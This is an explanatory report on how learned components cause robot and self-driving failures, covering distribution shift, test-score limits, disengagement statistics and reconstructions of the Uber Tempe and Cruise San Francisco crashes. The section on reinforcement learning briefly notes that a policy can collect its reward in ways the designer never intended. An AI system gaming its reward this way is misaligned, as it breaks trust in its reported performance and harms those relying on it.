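# Reliability of machine-learning components in robot control: where learned models cause failures

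## What do learned models do in a robot's control pipeline?

A learned component is a part of a robot's software whose behaviour comes from data. Engineers collect examples, choose a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers, and use an optimisation procedure to tune those numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples. The rest of the software follows rules and equations that people wrote. Self-driving cars, drones, robot arms and walking robots now combine the two. Learned components identify objects in camera images and forecast how people and vehicles will move, and in many newer robots they also determine the robot's movements. Engineers use learning because nobody can write rules for everything that a street or a kitchen may contain. Nobody can check a learned component against everything it will encounter either, so some of its mistakes are unexpected.

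A robot's control pipeline is the chain from sensors to motor commands. The Stanford textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting, in which every action changes what the sensors pick up next. Engineers call this closed-loop operation. In a program that sorts photographs, by contrast, a wrong label on one photograph has no effect on the next photograph.

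### A delivery drone and a household arm

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses two imagined robots as running examples, with designs near opposite ends of the range. One is a drone that delivers packages in a city. Its pipeline is modular, meaning that separate components do separate jobs and pass their results along through fixed interfaces.

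Perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into an estimate of where the drone is and what surrounds it. Finding objects in images now mostly relies on neural networks trained on labelled pictures. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) reports that such networks cut the error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, from 26 per cent to under 3 per cent. Estimating the drone's own position more often relies on hand-written filters, which use formulas from probability theory to combine satellite positioning, inertial sensor readings and a map.

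Prediction estimates where other drones, birds and people will be in the next few seconds. A programmer can write a simple version that assumes constant speed and direction. Learned models have an advantage in traffic, where motion depends on social conventions as well as physics. Planning then chooses a path to the address that avoids the drones, birds and people. Engineers usually write this stage by hand as a search or optimisation, but they can also train a model for it.

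Low-level control turns the path into propeller speeds. The usual method is again a hand-written controller, which measures how far the drone has strayed from the path and corrects for it. When a heavy package and gusty wind make the drone's response hard to describe with equations, engineers can use recorded flights to fit a learned dynamics model, which predicts the motion a given command will produce.

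These stages run independently, at different rates, and a late output can do as much damage as a wrong one. For a typical quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, Gammelli and colleagues give rates of about 30 images a second for the object detector, 2 updates a second for the three-dimensional map, 10 plans a second for the planner and 200 updates a second for the controller. The planner may therefore be using a map that is half a second old, and the controller runs about 20 times on each plan.

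The other robot is an arm that folds clothes, washes dishes and clears away rubbish in people's homes. It has an end-to-end design, in which a single neural network acts as the policy, the function that maps the robot's observations to its actions. The network still has to perceive and plan, but it produces no separate list of detected objects or planned path for an engineer to inspect. If the drone clips a tree, engineers can use its logs to find out whether the detector missed the tree or the planner chose a path too close to it, but there may be no such record when the arm drops a plate.

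Gammelli and colleagues report that the field is shifting towards end-to-end designs, which need less manual engineering and can capture interactions that are hard to write down. Engineers often still add hand-written code around the learned model, as a fallback or as a safety filter that overrides forbidden actions.

### Where a policy comes from

Imitation learning fits a policy to recorded demonstrations. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a person steers the robot arm by remote control while a computer records each observation and the person's action. Training then adjusts the network so that its actions match the recorded ones as closely as possible. Engineers don't have to define success explicitly, for example by specifying what counts as a well-folded shirt. The weakness is that the recordings cover only situations the demonstrator encountered, and the robot's own small mistakes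 can lead it into others.

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a numerical reward instead of demonstrations. The designer defines the reward, say for speed around a course, and the policy improves by trial and error, usually in simulation, where crashes do no damage. The reward is itself a hazard, because the policy can learn to collect it in ways the designer never intended. The results can be impressive but narrow. The National Academies report that racing drones trained this way beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but that human champions easily outperformed them once the track had changed slightly.

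A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. Developers start with a network already trained on huge collections of images and text, then train it further on robot data. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) distinguishes what such policies can do from how reliably they do it, and judges their reliability to be well below human level. A change in lighting, an object's position or the wording of the instruction can be enough to cause a failure.

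Many current policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk without using a new image, and then the policy computes the next one. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026), the policies tested on a small arm ran for between 24 and 100 steps before using a new image. At 30 steps a second, the rate of the training recordings, 100 steps take more than three seconds, during which the arm cannot respond to a ball that rolls away.

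### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a computer system's service departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state of the system that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. A fault can be present without causing an error, and many errors never affect the system's service.

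*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) applies this chain to learned models. The fault is an insufficiency in the trained model, which may result from missing training data or an unsuitable architecture. It has no effect until an input triggers it. The model then produces a wrong output, which is the error, and a failure follows if later processing steps do not compensate and the system takes an unsafe action. Suppose the drone's training images contained no cranes. This gap has no effect until a delivery takes the drone past a building site, where the detector reports free air in place of a crane's arm. Even then, the drone hits the crane only if its path leads that way and no other sensor corrects the error.

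*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), a paper on neural networks in highly automated driving, lists several perception errors besides missed objects: phantom objects, wrong sizes, unreliable confidence values and answers that take too long. It gives needless braking as an example of a failure of the whole vehicle.

Learned components differ from ordinary software mainly in where their faults are. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of a safety standard for cars, places the faults peculiar to machine learning in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set. An engineer will not find a gap in a training set by reading the code. The study finds no such difference at the output, where a faulty learned component gives a wrong answer for some input, just as faulty ordinary software does. Other documents use the terms "fault"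 and "error" differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard in which the error comes first and the fault is its manifestation in the software.

Reliability is also separate from safety. Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. For a robot, reliability means doing the task and safety means not causing harm. A drone that lands in the nearest empty field whenever a detection is doubtful may be safe, but it is unreliable because it delivers few packages. An arm that puts away every dish may still swing through the space where a child is standing if nobody specified that it must not, even when every component works correctly.

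Sinha and colleagues argue for judging the robot as a whole rather than each of its models separately. If a drone's detector misses a rare bird far away, probably nothing happens, but if it misses a nearby tree at high speed, the drone may not have time to avoid a collision. The robot must also keep acting even when a runtime monitor has flagged the detector's output as doubtful. The drone could land, but that creates a new danger if it comes down on a busy road.

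### When conditions differ from the training data

Training data are a sample of the conditions in the world, each of which occurs with some frequency. Statisticians call this pattern of frequencies a distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution the training data came from and the one the robot encounters in use. In the usual notation, x is the input, such as an image, y is the correct answer, such as "pedestrian", and p is probability.

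In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the right answer for any given input, p(y | x), stays the same. This happens when a drone whose vision model was trained on daytime images flies at night. The model should still label a tree as a tree, but the tree's image now resembles little in the training set.

In a label shift, the frequency of the answers, p(y), changes, but the appearance of each kind of object, p(x | y), does not. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector used in a new country with more pedestrians. Suppose, for illustration, that a certain blurred outline appears in 10 per cent of images with a pedestrian and 1 per cent of images without one. If one image in a hundred contains a pedestrian, the outline indicates a pedestrian about 9 per cent of the time, but if one image in ten does, this rises to about 53 per cent. A detector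 tuned to streets with fewer pedestrians will therefore dismiss the outline too readily in the new country.

In a concept shift, the relation between the input and the correct output changes. For example, as a drone's motors wear, the same command produces a different motion, so a dynamics model fitted when the drone was new becomes less accurate even though the commands resemble those in its training data.

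A robot's own behaviour can shift its inputs away from the training data. For example, engineers may use data from slow, cautious flights to train a model of how others react to a drone. If the drone then flies aggressively, the others react in ways the data doesn't contain. Engineers call an input unlike the training data out-of-distribution, although Sinha and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed, precise definition of the term. Deliberate attacks, such as the stickers that made a model read stop signs as speed limits in one experiment, are a different problem because an opponent searches for an input that triggers the failure.

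A model can also fail without any distribution shift, because a finite training set contains few or no examples of rare situations. If a situation appears in one image in 100,000, a training set of 100,000 independent images has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of it, since (1 − 1/100,000) to the power of 100,000 is about 0.37. A drone that processes 30 images a second processes 100,000 in under an hour, and a fleet of drones will eventually encounter the situation.

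A few examples of a rare case may not help much either, because training usually minimises the average error, and rare cases contribute little to that average. Sinha and colleagues describe an arm that learns ten household tasks, where the best average may come from sweeping floors worse in order to load dishwashers better. The arm would then work poorly for a household that mostly wants its floors swept, despite its good average score.

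### Why a test score is not a failure rate

Developers usually judge a model on a test set, a collection of examples that they kept out of training. The score is an average over separate inputs. Burton's definition of acceptable safety shows what it leaves out. In simplified form, the probability that a model breaks a safety requirement is

P(failure) = Σ P(i) · F(i)

where the sum runs over all inputs i in the operating domain, the places, weather and traffic in which the system may run. P(i) is the probability of meeting input i, and F(i) is 1 if the model's output for it breaks the requirement and 0 if not. A test score gives equal weight to whatever the testers collected. Nobody knows P(i) for a city street, so a measured failure rate is only ever an approximation, and it will be too low if triggering inputs are more common on the street than in the test set.

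The order of a model's mistakes also matters. A drone's detector might miss an object in 1 per cent of images, and ten misses in a row might put the drone in danger. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is one in 10²⁰. If they all involve thin cables against a grey sky, the detector may miss a cable in every image until the drone hits it. The test score is 99 per cent in both cases. Developers shuffle images from many trips and kinds of weather, but a vehicle will probably meet only one kind of weather on a given trip, so its misses tend to cluster.

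A policy's test scores can also differ from its performance on the robot because its own actions determine which situations it faces next. Cowling measured this on a real arm with four types of policy, trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations of picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket. Cowling scored the policies by how far their actions were from the demonstrator's on 25 held-out demonstrations, and compared the scores with the results of 930 rollouts, or complete attempts, on the robot. Diffusion Policy, an imitation method that produces actions by removing noise from random numbers step by step, had the lowest error of all when trained on unedited recordings. But it succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts, and the arm never left its rest position in 96 per cent of the 110.

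A test set made of demonstrations cannot contain this failure, in which the robot holds still when it should move, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. The unedited recordings even encouraged the failure, since they start before the operator begins moving, and holding still is the correct output for those images. In a paired comparison, cutting the idle openings from the training data raised success from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70, but the held-out error did not reflect the improvement.

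The ranking is upside down partly because the error covers 24 steps for Diffusion Policy and up to 100 for the others, and errors grow with the distance into the future. But this does not explain the results for two VLAs that Cowling scored over the same 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, they succeeded in 38 and 73 per cent of rollouts, although their errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11. Among the rollouts in which the arm started, they succeeded in 71 and 73 per cent, so the held-out error was a fair guide to the part of the task that demonstrations show. The laboratory was also dimmer during the rollouts than during the recordings, a covariate shift that the test set could not reveal. These numbers come from one task on one arm and may be quite different elsewhere. But on any arm or task, a test set will miss failures to start if it consists only of demonstrations in which someone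 was already doing the job.

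## How often is the learned part to blame when a robot fails?

No published study gives the share of failures caused by learned components for robots in general. In the closest studies, which sort failures by cause, the overall share ranges from zero to about two-thirds. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a failure and who decided the cause.

### A day with 96 robots

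In October 2026, *Learning from Fleet Experience* described a run in which 96 two-armed robots packed phones into boxes. They all used the same vision-language-action model (VLA), which ran on remote servers while the researchers kept training it on the robots' attempts. The robots made 9,834 attempts between 10:37 and 18:30, with an hour's break for lunch.

The researchers logged 30 fault incidents on 22 of the robots. Nineteen began with a compute or network fault, such as a computer running out of memory. Nine began with faulty hardware in the chassis, joints, batteries or sensors, and two with a robot that was not ready, for instance one that nobody had switched on. Robot 20, for example, lost the link to a motion sensor in its base and was back at work within 13 minutes. The fleet lost 8.3 of its 660 robot-hours (1.3 per cent) to the incidents.

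None of the 30 incidents began with the learned policy, but the three incident categories don't include it. An incident here is something that stops a robot from working. A robot that lets the lid topple off the box is still working, so the operator marks the attempt as failed and resets the table. The researchers recorded these failed attempts separately in a chart of the whole day but gave no total. They mention only that robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their attempts and robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs.

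They did publish failure counts for tests on two other robots, which supplied no training data. The starting policy failed in 25 of 120 attempts at packing a phone, and the policy trained with the 96 robots failed in 2 of 120. Even at the lower rate, 9,834 attempts would include about 160 failures, more than five times the number of fault incidents. The real number was probably higher, since the policy was still learning during the run.

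The same tests come close to measuring the learned component's share of failures, because only the policy changed while the robots, task and scoring rules stayed the same. A better policy could evidently avoid most of the 25 failures. Over all five tasks in the study, failures fell from 114 to 16 in 600 attempts. The scoring was strict, however. In phone packing, an attempt failed if the robot made no progress for more than eight seconds or missed its grasp three times in a row. Six people steering the robots by remote control failed in 30 of 120 packing attempts under the same success criteria, slightly more often than the researchers' starting policy.

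### Bugs in hand-written code

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework in which separate programs, called nodes, do jobs such as route planning or motor control and send each other messages. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked at bugs that arise between components rather than within one. The researchers searched 1,402 closed bug reports from ten ROS projects by keyword, checked the matches by hand and found 364 interaction bugs. They analysed a random sample of 121.

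In 19 per cent of the sample, developers had connected nodes incorrectly. Half of the bugs that involved hardware came from mismanaged hardware resources. An interaction bug can be as small as a misspelt channel name, which leaves a node without data, but the effects can be serious. In one case, a cancel request from the user interface crashed the control module, and the robot kept moving after hitting an obstacle.

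The sample was unlikely to include bugs caused by badly trained models, because Chen and colleagues left out any bug without an available fix in the code, and developers usually fix a gap in a training set by adding data and retraining. Most of the ten projects also deal with navigation, motion planning and hardware drivers. The study is therefore good evidence that the connections between components fail, but it cannot show how often they fail compared with learned models.

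An older survey has the same limitation. *Results of the Survey Failures in Robotics and Intelligent Systems* (Wienke and Wrede, 2017) reports 61 complete responses, mostly from university researchers, to a survey sent out in January 2015. Respondents rated hardware as the most frequent cause of failure, ahead of configuration, coordination, deployment, communication and logic errors. Learned models were not among the causes they could rate. When respondents were asked for a typical bug, though, 10 of the 21 answers described basic programming mistakes such as memory leaks. Wienke and Wrede suggest that developers spot these mistakes at once and consider them part of the job, not system failures.

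The survey's list omitted the environment because it is not a defect in any component, but eight respondents wrote it in anyway. Some of those entries might now be classified as distribution shift and therefore attributed to the learned component. The answers also rely on memory and opinion, and they predate today's learned policies.

### Reports from self-driving cars

The best-known figure for failures attributed to learned components comes from California. Since 2014 the state has required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report disengagements, in which a test driver takes over from the software because of a technical failure or some other concern. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles*, studied 5,328 disengagements from September 2014 to November 2016 and attributed 64 per cent to machine learning. Perception accounted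 for about 44 per cent of all disengagements, and planning and control for about 20 per cent. Faults in computers, sensors and ordinary software made up roughly another third.

The researchers had no access to the cars. Their program searched the companies' own descriptions for key phrases and gave each report the label that shared the most phrases with it. The machine-learning category, whose full name is "ML/Design", covers any situation the car was not designed to handle. It also covers rain, sun glare, and cyclists or building sites that the car failed to detect. The companies had not disclosed how their systems worked, so some of the planners in this category may have been entirely hand-written.

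The published breakdown by company covers five of them:

| Company | Disengagements | Perception | Planning and control | Computing system | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 572 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 0% |
| Waymo | 464 | 53% | 10% | 36% | 0% |
| Volkswagen | 260 | 3% | 0% | 83% | 14% |
| Tesla | 182 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Nissan | 135 | 50% | 36% | 14% | 0% |

Banerjee and colleagues excluded Tesla because the causes of its disengagements were nearly all unknown. The other four companies in the breakdown had 1,431 disengagements, of which 921 (64 per cent) were machine-learning cases. The headline figure therefore seems to rest on four companies and about a quarter of the reports. Mercedes-Benz, Bosch and GM Cruise, which filed 3,711 of the 5,328 disengagements, do not appear in the breakdown.

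Leaving out Volkswagen as well would raise the share to 78 per cent. All of Volkswagen's disengagements were automatic, meaning the car itself gave up control, whereas test drivers started about half of Waymo's. This may explain why Volkswagen's share is so much lower, because a car can easily detect that a program has stopped responding, but it usually takes a person to notice that the car has failed to detect a pedestrian.

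Later counts use other categories. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites an analysis by Boggs and colleagues that attributed 35 per cent of disengagements to planning, 26 per cent to hardware and software, 21 per cent to perception and 7 per cent to control. Zhang, Yang and Zhou's *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) covered 2014 to 2020 and traced more than 75 per cent of disengagements to perception, localisation and mapping, planning or control. Because these categories describe what a component does and not whether it was trained or hand-written, adding them up does not give the share of disengagements caused by learned components.

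Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, sorted by cause the 6,584 disengagements that 21 companies reported for 2023. In 1,926 (29 per cent), the car had predicted something wrongly and then produced an unsatisfactory motion plan. Learned models often do the predicting, so this is probably the closest recent figure for how often the learned part is to blame. But each company tends to fill in its own template, so the 6,584 reports contain only 312 different descriptions, and the cause assigned to hundreds of disengagements may depend on one stock sentence.

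California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also cautions in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies. Companies need not report disengagements in vehicles that run under deployment permits. The department is now moving to other measures, and its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking among them. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, stakeholders had wanted to stop the over-reporting of routine deactivations unrelated to safety. The new data should be more relevant to safety, but a record of hard braking still doesn't identify the component that made the car brake.

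### One event, several causes

People can disagree about the cause of a failure even when they have a detailed report. Banerjee and colleagues describe a collision in Mountain View, California, in which a Waymo prototype decided to yield to a pedestrian but did not stop. The test driver took over as a precaution and braked, and a vehicle changing lanes behind the car hit it. The disengagement report lists the cause as either a reckless road user or an incorrect prediction of behaviour. Legally, the other driver caused the accident. Banerjee and colleagues attribute it to the learned perception system, which in their view did not recognise in time how the scene was changing.

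These answers are compatible. Because later stages can make up for a model's error, engineers can often prevent a failure in more than one place. They might retrain the perception model or write a rule that slows the car earlier near a crossing. Naming a single cause therefore also means choosing which part should have been different. Some of the reports in Ward's data name several causes, and six of the eight combinations include a problem with the motion plan. Ward takes this as a sign that a problem in one component often leads to a bad decision about how to move.

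Bugs in hand-written code can also cause faults in a learned model. In the system behind the 96 robots, a control program could crash while the servers were still computing its robot's next action. If the restarted program accepted that action, the arm would move according to a situation that no longer existed, and the training data would pair the action with the wrong image. Neither mistake would produce an error message, and the policy would learn from the mismatch. The researchers prevented this by tagging each message with the identity of the program it belonged to. Without the tags, a bug in message handling could have made the policy perform poorly, and anyone counting failures would probably have blamed the training.

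Swapping one component and keeping everything else the same, as in the phone-packing tests, gives a firmer answer than reading reports because it shows how many failures a different policy avoids. But few companies can repeat a road accident 120 times to make that comparison.

### The fall of the H2-X

Investigators could reconstruct the Uber and Cruise accidents from records of what the cars had detected and done. For most accidents with humanoid robots, the public has a video and some news reports. On 22 October 2026, the Chinese company Unitree showed its new H2-X humanoid at a conference in Hangzhou. Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026) reports that the robot stumbled during a side flip and that part of its leg came off.

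The reports differ on the order of events. According to Lebanon24's *روبوت يستعرض مهاراته القتالية… فتُخلع ساقه أمام الجمهور!* (2026), which relays a report from the technology site TechNode, the robot lost its balance on landing and fell on its side, and the fall tore off its lower right leg at the joint. According to HK01's *宇樹科技機械人大型奔現翻車！宣傳片踢凹車門 現場騰空自爆飛腳*, the leg broke first, with a loud crack, and this made the robot collapse.

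If the robot lost its balance before the leg broke, that would suggest a controller fault, and the reverse order would suggest a leg fault, but neither order would be conclusive. Both outlets mention that a delay of a few milliseconds in the robot's response at landing can overload the pin in the leg joint, so a late correction could break a sound leg before the robot visibly lost its balance. A weak joint could also make a robot fall even if its controller was working correctly.

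It is also unclear whether a learned policy was in control. Kikar HaShabbat's *שומר הראש מהעתיד* notes that Unitree had not made clear whether the robot in its launch video was acting autonomously, being controlled remotely or following a pre-programmed sequence. To determine what caused the fall, an investigator would need at least a description of the controller, the broken part, and a timed record of each joint's commands and actual movements. The news reports contain none of these.

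Incident reports can be vague about what failed. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) attributes a series of crashes in August 2026 to "technical failures". Collecting more news stories may not help much. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared media reports of self-driving incidents with the collision reports that California requires by law. The mandatory reports showed five changes in the pattern of collisions, but only two of them appeared in the media data.

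OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) attributes a malfunction in the H1, an older Unitree humanoid, to badly tuned rebalancing algorithms. In Mediafax's *Un robot umanoid a devenit violent în timpul unei prezentări*, apparently about the same event, the organisers blame a safety cable attached to the robot's head, because the balancing algorithms were meant for free movement. Both explanations may be true, since the cable could have triggered the malfunction and the controller could have been at fault for not coping with it.

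Another H1 began to thrash while hanging from a crane, and the crane came down within centimetres of the technicians. According to TGRT Haber's *Şaşkın robot bir anda çıldırdı, teknisyenler canını zor kurtardı*, the REK Robotics team operating the robot explained that it had run a full-body control policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. If the policy was meant for a robot standing on the floor, it was not built to handle the inputs it received in mid-air. But it was the team that started the policy in mid-air, and a written check for ground contact could have prevented that.

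## How does a perception error become a wrong movement?

Investigators have published second-by-second accounts of two self-driving car accidents, detailed enough to trace an error from the sensors to the wheels. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. The cars' sensors had detected each woman before the impact. The outcomes depended partly on learned models and partly on the rules engineers had written for using the models' output.

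### Tempe, March 2018

The Uber car, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own sensors and software, was travelling at about 45 mph after dark, with one employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar first detected the woman when the car was more than 100 metres away, and lidar, a laser scanner, supplied the later classifications.

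| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
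| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software assigned each object a goal based on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally have the goal of continuing along that lane. The software then predicted the object's path from its goal and earlier positions. An object in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software also stopped using its earlier positions.

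At an ordinary walking pace, the woman would have moved about five metres towards the car's lane between 5.2 and 1.5 seconds before impact. Her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing, whatever class the software assigned her. But each time the software changed her class, it treated her as a new object with no tracking history, and when the class stayed the same for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the road like a car or a cyclist.

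The unstable classes were probably errors in a learned model, although the NTSB does not describe how Uber built the classifier. Some uncertainty was reasonable, since a person pushing a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist. The more serious fault was in the interface between the classifier and the path prediction, which relied on the class staying the same even though the classifier kept changing it. A classifier usually computes a score for every class. Suppose the scores are 36 per cent for vehicle, 34 per cent for bicycle and 30 per cent for other. If the next stage receives only the top class, a shift of two or three points can change its input from a definite "vehicle" to a definite "bicycle".

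A better classifier might not have been enough, because Uber's software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed and direction, but only if it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian.

The software classified the woman as a stationary object 1.5 seconds before impact and planned to steer to the right of her. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she was fully in the car's way and the plan no longer worked. Another hand-written rule then delayed braking. Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, and the deceleration could increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required harder braking than this, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard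 and searched for another path, or until the employee took over. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres.

The employee received no alert when the delay began, and the car travelled about 19 metres during the delay. After that, the software could brake up to its limits only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

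Under Uber's limits, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, so it was already too late to stop when the software recognised the emergency. Stopping from about 45 mph within those limits takes roughly 42 metres. The car was still about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software predicted that the "bicycle" would stay in the left lane. A correct prediction at that point would have left just enough room to stop.

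The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking might also have helped, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph before impact in the other three. These results are optimistic because the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

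That left the employee as the main safeguard. She looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for about five of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors.

Uber resumed road testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a 25 mph limit and two employees in each car. It had changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It had also removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and found a way to keep Volvo's braking system on. When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software, the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and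 began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version contained other changes too, so it is impossible to tell from this test which of them would have saved her.

### San Francisco, October 2023

A woman walked into a crosswalk against the signal and stopped in a traffic lane. A human driver in a Nissan hit her there, and the impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators after the accident, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with many technical details redacted.

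*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the timelines from the two reports. The robotaxi had been accelerating while the woman crossed its lane, because a learned prediction model had forecast that she would clear it in time. She did, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether Cruise cars drove cautiously enough around pedestrians. It cited two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

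About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The planner did not treat this as a warning because it checked only whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's own. The fault at this step was in how the planner used the learned predictions, which were good enough.

After the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi's software tracked her only intermittently. A person tumbling off a car roof probably looks different from most pedestrians in a training set, though the public version of the analysis does not show which parts of the tracking system were learned. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi had to command braking by that moment to prevent contact. The software commanded braking 0.25 seconds before impact, after detecting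 that something occupied the space ahead, and the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Koopman disputes that the accident was almost unavoidable, arguing that a pedestrian stopped in traffic and then a collision a few feet away were both reasons for the car to slow down. They differ mainly over how much a self-driving car should anticipate, but nobody disputes that an attentive driver would have remained stopped after the impact.

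The robotaxi instead used a separate collision detection system to choose its next move. To work out which side of the car had been hit, the system used the object's tracked position just before impact. The woman was so low and close that the car's body hid most of her from the relevant lidar sensors, which detected only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane. This made the tracked position wrong, so the system recorded a side impact.

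The rules required an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but for this supposed side collision they required the car to pull over into the outermost lane. Pulling over can be sensible after a minor scrape, because a car that stays in traffic may cause another accident. The rule was dangerous here because the diagnosis was wrong. The diagnosis relied on accurate tracking at the moment of contact, when an object is in the area around the car where the lidar performs worst.

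The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again 0.05 seconds later. It was already in the outermost lane, but a second error, a mislabelled lane edge in its map, caused the software to treat the car's position as an unacceptable place to stop. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

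The car stopped because its left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others. The software misclassified this as a malfunction and ended the manoeuvre, and the car came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. This error happened to help, since the software had still not recognised that a person was under the car.

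Exponent found no evidence that broken hardware or faulty software had contributed, but it counted only malfunctions as faults. Burton also counts a model's insufficiencies, and by that definition there were several faults. Testing each component against its own specification might not have revealed them, because the problem came from assumptions built into one component about another.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that after the crash with a pedestrian, the car could have waited for confirmation from remote staff before moving. The collision software would not have needed to recognise the woman to do this, because it already treated anything other than a vehicle or a similarly large object as a possible pedestrian. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then.

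Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers the collision detection system in 950 cars. After one of its cars dragged a woman, Cruise updated the software so that a car in the same situation would remain stationary. California's DMV had already suspended the company's driverless permit, accusing it of not disclosing the dragging. In December 2024, S&P Global reported that General Motors would stop funding the robotaxi business and move the work into driver assistance for private cars.

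### Why the same error can be harmless or fatal

Both cars had trouble classifying a pedestrian. In Tempe this was disastrous because each change of class erased the record of her earlier positions. In San Francisco, Exponent found that the intermittent classification did not contribute to the pullover, because the collision rules were the same for a pedestrian and an unidentified small object. The error in the San Francisco pedestrian's position did contribute, because the choice between stopping and pulling over depended on that position.

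Whether a perception error changes a car's movement also depends on the surroundings. If the woman in Tempe had been standing still on the central reservation, the same changes of class would probably have had no effect on the car's movement. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses this idea in a method for deciding when to react. Once a runtime monitor has flagged a perception failure, the method constructs another plausible version of the scene and compares the risk of the car's current plan in the two versions. A large misjudgement about a car that the plan never approaches has little effect on the estimated risk, but a small one about a car directly ahead may trigger a safety manoeuvre. In tests on recorded driving, the method scored twice as high as the best alternative on a measure that penalises both missed dangers and false alarms.

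Braking at every doubtful detection, though simpler, creates another hazard. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* concerns unexpected braking, which can cause a driver following closely to hit the car from behind. Uber's one-second delay was meant to avoid such unnecessary manoeuvres. It reduced the harm from false alarms but also slowed the response to real hazards.

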